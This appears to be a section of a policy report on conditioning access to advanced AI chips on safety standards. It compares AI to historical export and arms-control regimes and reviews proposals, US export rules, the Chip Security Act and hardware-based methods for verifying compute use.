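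Inspections had gaps too. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq worked on nuclear weapons in secret while inspectors regularly visited its declared sites. From 1997, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) offered countries a stronger agreement that gives inspectors access to more places.

### Which of these conditions AI meets

| Condition | Precedent | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Members control most of the supply | All three | Yes for advanced chips, but China is building its own |
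| Outsiders gain access by complying | All three | No, the controls on China set no safety standard |
| Members agree on how to measure compliance | 40 recommendations, tonnes of chemicals, amounts of uranium | No, testers still disagree about the same model |
| Someone can detect cheating | Air samples, nuclear inspections | Partly, for large data centres |
| Poorer countries get help | The ozone fund | Very little |
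| Joining costs less than staying out | Most countries under the ozone treaty | Perhaps for countries that import chips, but not clearly for the United States or China |

AI best meets the supply condition. The largest obstacle is probably the lack of an agreed measure, since a coalition can't fairly punish a country for failing a test whose results vary between laboratories.

### Designs that demand safety

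In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues propose a system modelled partly on the FATF. Countries would create an international AI organisation and agree on minimum standards for regulating civilian AI. The organisation would check whether each country had adopted and was enforcing them. It would certify countries rather than companies or models, so national regulators would still do the daily work. Members would refuse imports made using AI if they came from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export chips to those countries. A country could regain access by fixing its rules.

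This design clearly requires safety, although it leaves out military AI. The import ban would be hard to apply, because a customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car. The members of the Montreal Protocol had a similar problem with electronics that factories had cleaned with CFCs but that contained none. They decided in 1993 that banning such products wasn't feasible. A ban on chip exports or on direct access to models would be easier to enforce.

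Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes that the main chip suppliers, the United States and its allies, first regulate frontier AI at home and then share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also coordinate, including on chip controls, to stop non-members from undercutting these rules. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American programme that offered civilian nuclear technology to other countries. This design also requires safety rules, but it depends on the suppliers adopting them first. If the United States coordinated the chip controls but never passed the domestic rules, the result would be an ordinary supply coalition.

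*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to pause large training runs worldwide. A registry would track who had chips, export controls and production limits would restrict how many anyone could get, and the chips would stop working after a set number of operations. The paper acknowledges that neither the technology nor the political will is ready.

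Any such cap would have to fall quickly to keep a given capability out of reach. If the compute needed for that capability drops sixfold a year, a cap of 10^26 operations would have to fall to about 2.8 × 10^24 within two years. A run at the lower cap would take about 800 H100s for 100 days, compared with 29,000 at the original cap. Regulators would then have to watch many more, much smaller data centres.

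### What the American rules require

The diffusion rule of January 2025, since withdrawn, let a company that wanted to build large data centres abroad apply for a general authorisation instead of a licence for each shipment. In return, the company had to meet the cybersecurity standard that the US government sets for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems. It also had to secure its buildings, screen staff and report on its chips. American companies had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any single country that was not among the closest US allies.

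Better security improves safety somewhat, because a thief who copies a model can remove its safeguards. But these conditions did not require companies to test models for dangerous abilities or to withhold models that failed. The limits on location had more to do with keeping computing power under friendly control.

The November 2026 rule is narrower. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 units each. Linked data centres count together, which makes it harder to avoid the rule by spreading a customer's work across several sites.

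None of the changes that Morrison Foerster lists depends on how a customer tests its models, so careful and reckless Chinese laboratories face the same licence requirement. The Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule says it is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). The rule also formally removes most of the diffusion rule, including its controls on model parameters. The November rule's checks on who owns a data centre's customers may still help a future safety regime a little.

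### How chips could help verify an agreement

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. By early August it had 1,324 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the tools would have to verify that a slowdown was happening and hold every company to the same rules at once. The letter is good evidence that people close to the technology want such tools, but not that the tools would work. Most signatories work for companies that are already ahead, and an equal slowdown could help those companies keep their lead.

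A location check can show roughly where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Over ordinary fibre, a chip in Shenzhen would take at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, about 2,600 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up. The method fails if someone extracts the key, gets no answer from a chip that is offline, and can't show what the chip is computing.

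*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) compares the estimated 450,000 chips smuggled into China in two years to one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. That is a small share of the world's chips, but a country might need only one such supercomputer to break a limit on training. A safety agreement would therefore require much more complete tracking than an export control meant to preserve a lead.

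Workload reporting covers what the chips are running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware-related methods of monitoring, verification and enforcement.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Who used how many chips, and for how long | Ready, but only within one company |
| Electricity monitoring | That a site runs a large number of chips | Ready for rough detection |
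| Classifying workloads from power, network and chip use | Whether a customer is training AI | Ready if the customer cooperates |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who is behind an account | Needs engineering and cooperation between companies |
| Counting operations on the chip | How much computing a chip has done | Needs research |
| Cryptographic proof of training | Whether a training run followed the rules | Among the least mature |

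Classifiers have identified AI training correctly 95% of the time across ten types of model. But nobody has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their work, and their accuracy falls when a customer splits a training run between cloud companies. Power use alone can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

Counting operations on the chip would give regulators more direct evidence. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for this, but they were designed to find faults, and anyone who controls the chip's internal software might be able to alter them. One alternative is to scatter 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, using less than 1% of its transistors. Another is to put a separate processor in a tamper-proof case to check everything that enters or leaves the chip. The separate processor would be easier to protect physically, but if it failed, the whole system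 would fail, and no one has published how much it would slow the chip down.

Ansari cites an estimate that such counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to install widely. If work had started in late 2026, they would be widespread between mid-2032 and late 2034. Chips already in use would not have them. Those chips would soon make up a small share of the world's computing capacity if it kept growing 3.3-fold a year, but even 1% of today's stock could carry out a training run of 10^26 operations.

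Inspectors would still have to visit data centres to count chips and check their serial numbers against a registry. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes that chips also save occasional fingerprints of the model they are training. The developer would keep records of the training run, and inspectors could use them to rerun short parts of it and check that the fingerprints match.

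Inspectors would need to check only a small sample of chips. Suppose a company secretly uses 10,000 of its 100,000 chips for a banned training run. An inspector who checks 29 chips at random has about a 95% chance of picking at least one of the 10,000, because the chance of missing them all is 0.9^29, or about 5%. But the inspector would have no chance of finding them if the company kept them in a building it never declared, just as Iraq kept some of its nuclear sites secret.

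### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require exporters of advanced American chips to check that the chips have not gone to a forbidden destination. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, described the bill as "about winning the AI Arms Race". It is aimed at smuggling and sets no safety standard for models trained on the chips.

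The committee's version leaves the choice of method to the Commerce Department, which could require location checks or only periodic inspections. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that inspections should be random or at very short notice, since a company that knows the date can return its chips before the inspectors arrive. The committee also lengthened the deadlines. The department would have a year, instead of the original 180 days, to require a first set of measures. It would then have two years to study stronger ones and up to two more to require them. If the bill became law in December 2026 with that text, the stronger measures might not be compulsory until the end of 2030.

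Chipmakers disagree about whether tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other American chip companies, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) says Nvidia's representatives told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, that they could do it, though never in writing, according to Foster. Nvidia already sells a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country they are in. The basic technology therefore seems to exist, although a tool for honest customers is different from one that resists smugglers.

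The bill gained support after Jensen Huang's Senate hearing in early December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the annual defence bill text released by House Republicans on 8 December included new tracking requirements. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) listed the Chip Security Act as one of three export-control bills in the package and predicted that Congress would pass it within days. The House had not voted as of 9 December.

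One of the other two bills would stop sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell series for at least 18 months, and China couldn't shorten that period by adopting safety rules. The *Chip Security Act* (2025) comes slightly closer to conditional access. Its original text, published by the Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, suggests that better tracking could allow larger and faster shipments to partner countries, but those countries would qualify by preventing chip diversion, not by making their AI safer.

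### Objections and replies

Critics object that an excluded country will build its own supply, as India did with reactors and China is doing with chips. Supporters can reply that under a conditional system the country can comply instead, which is cheaper. This is probably true for countries such as Malaysia or Brazil, which want data centres and have no chip industry to protect. It is much less convincing for China, which has discouraged its companies from buying American chips they could legally get, and so is unlikely to change its safety laws for permission to buy more. Conditional access therefore has the most influence over countries with few frontier developers, though it could still stop a developer from moving to a country with weak rules.

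A coalition could also use safety as an excuse for keeping rivals behind. The American record gives other countries reason to suspect this, since the November rule and the committee's statement on the Chip Security Act are about denying chips to China. India's nuclear exemption suggests that even a sincere coalition may bend its rules for a friend. Trager and colleagues' design would help, because an international organisation would judge every country, including the chip suppliers, by the same standard. A coalition could also copy the Montreal Protocol and exempt any outsider that met the standard without joining. If the members refused, outsiders could fairly conclude that safety was not the real aim.

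Verification may also expose secrets. A record of how a company uses its chips could help a competitor copy its methods, and a government may not want foreigners to know where its data centres are. A mechanism that lets an outsider stop a chip would attract hackers. In July 2025, China's internet regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking when it questioned Nvidia about the H20, so even proposing verification can make customers distrust the product.

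Some methods reveal very little. A location check needs only a signature and a travel time, and a fingerprint of a model can confirm a record without showing the model's parameters. Ansari argues that it is enough for inspectors to be able to see when someone has tampered with the hardware, as nuclear inspectors do with seals. That standard is easier to meet than making tampering impossible, but rival governments would still have to agree on who designs the hardware and who may examine it.
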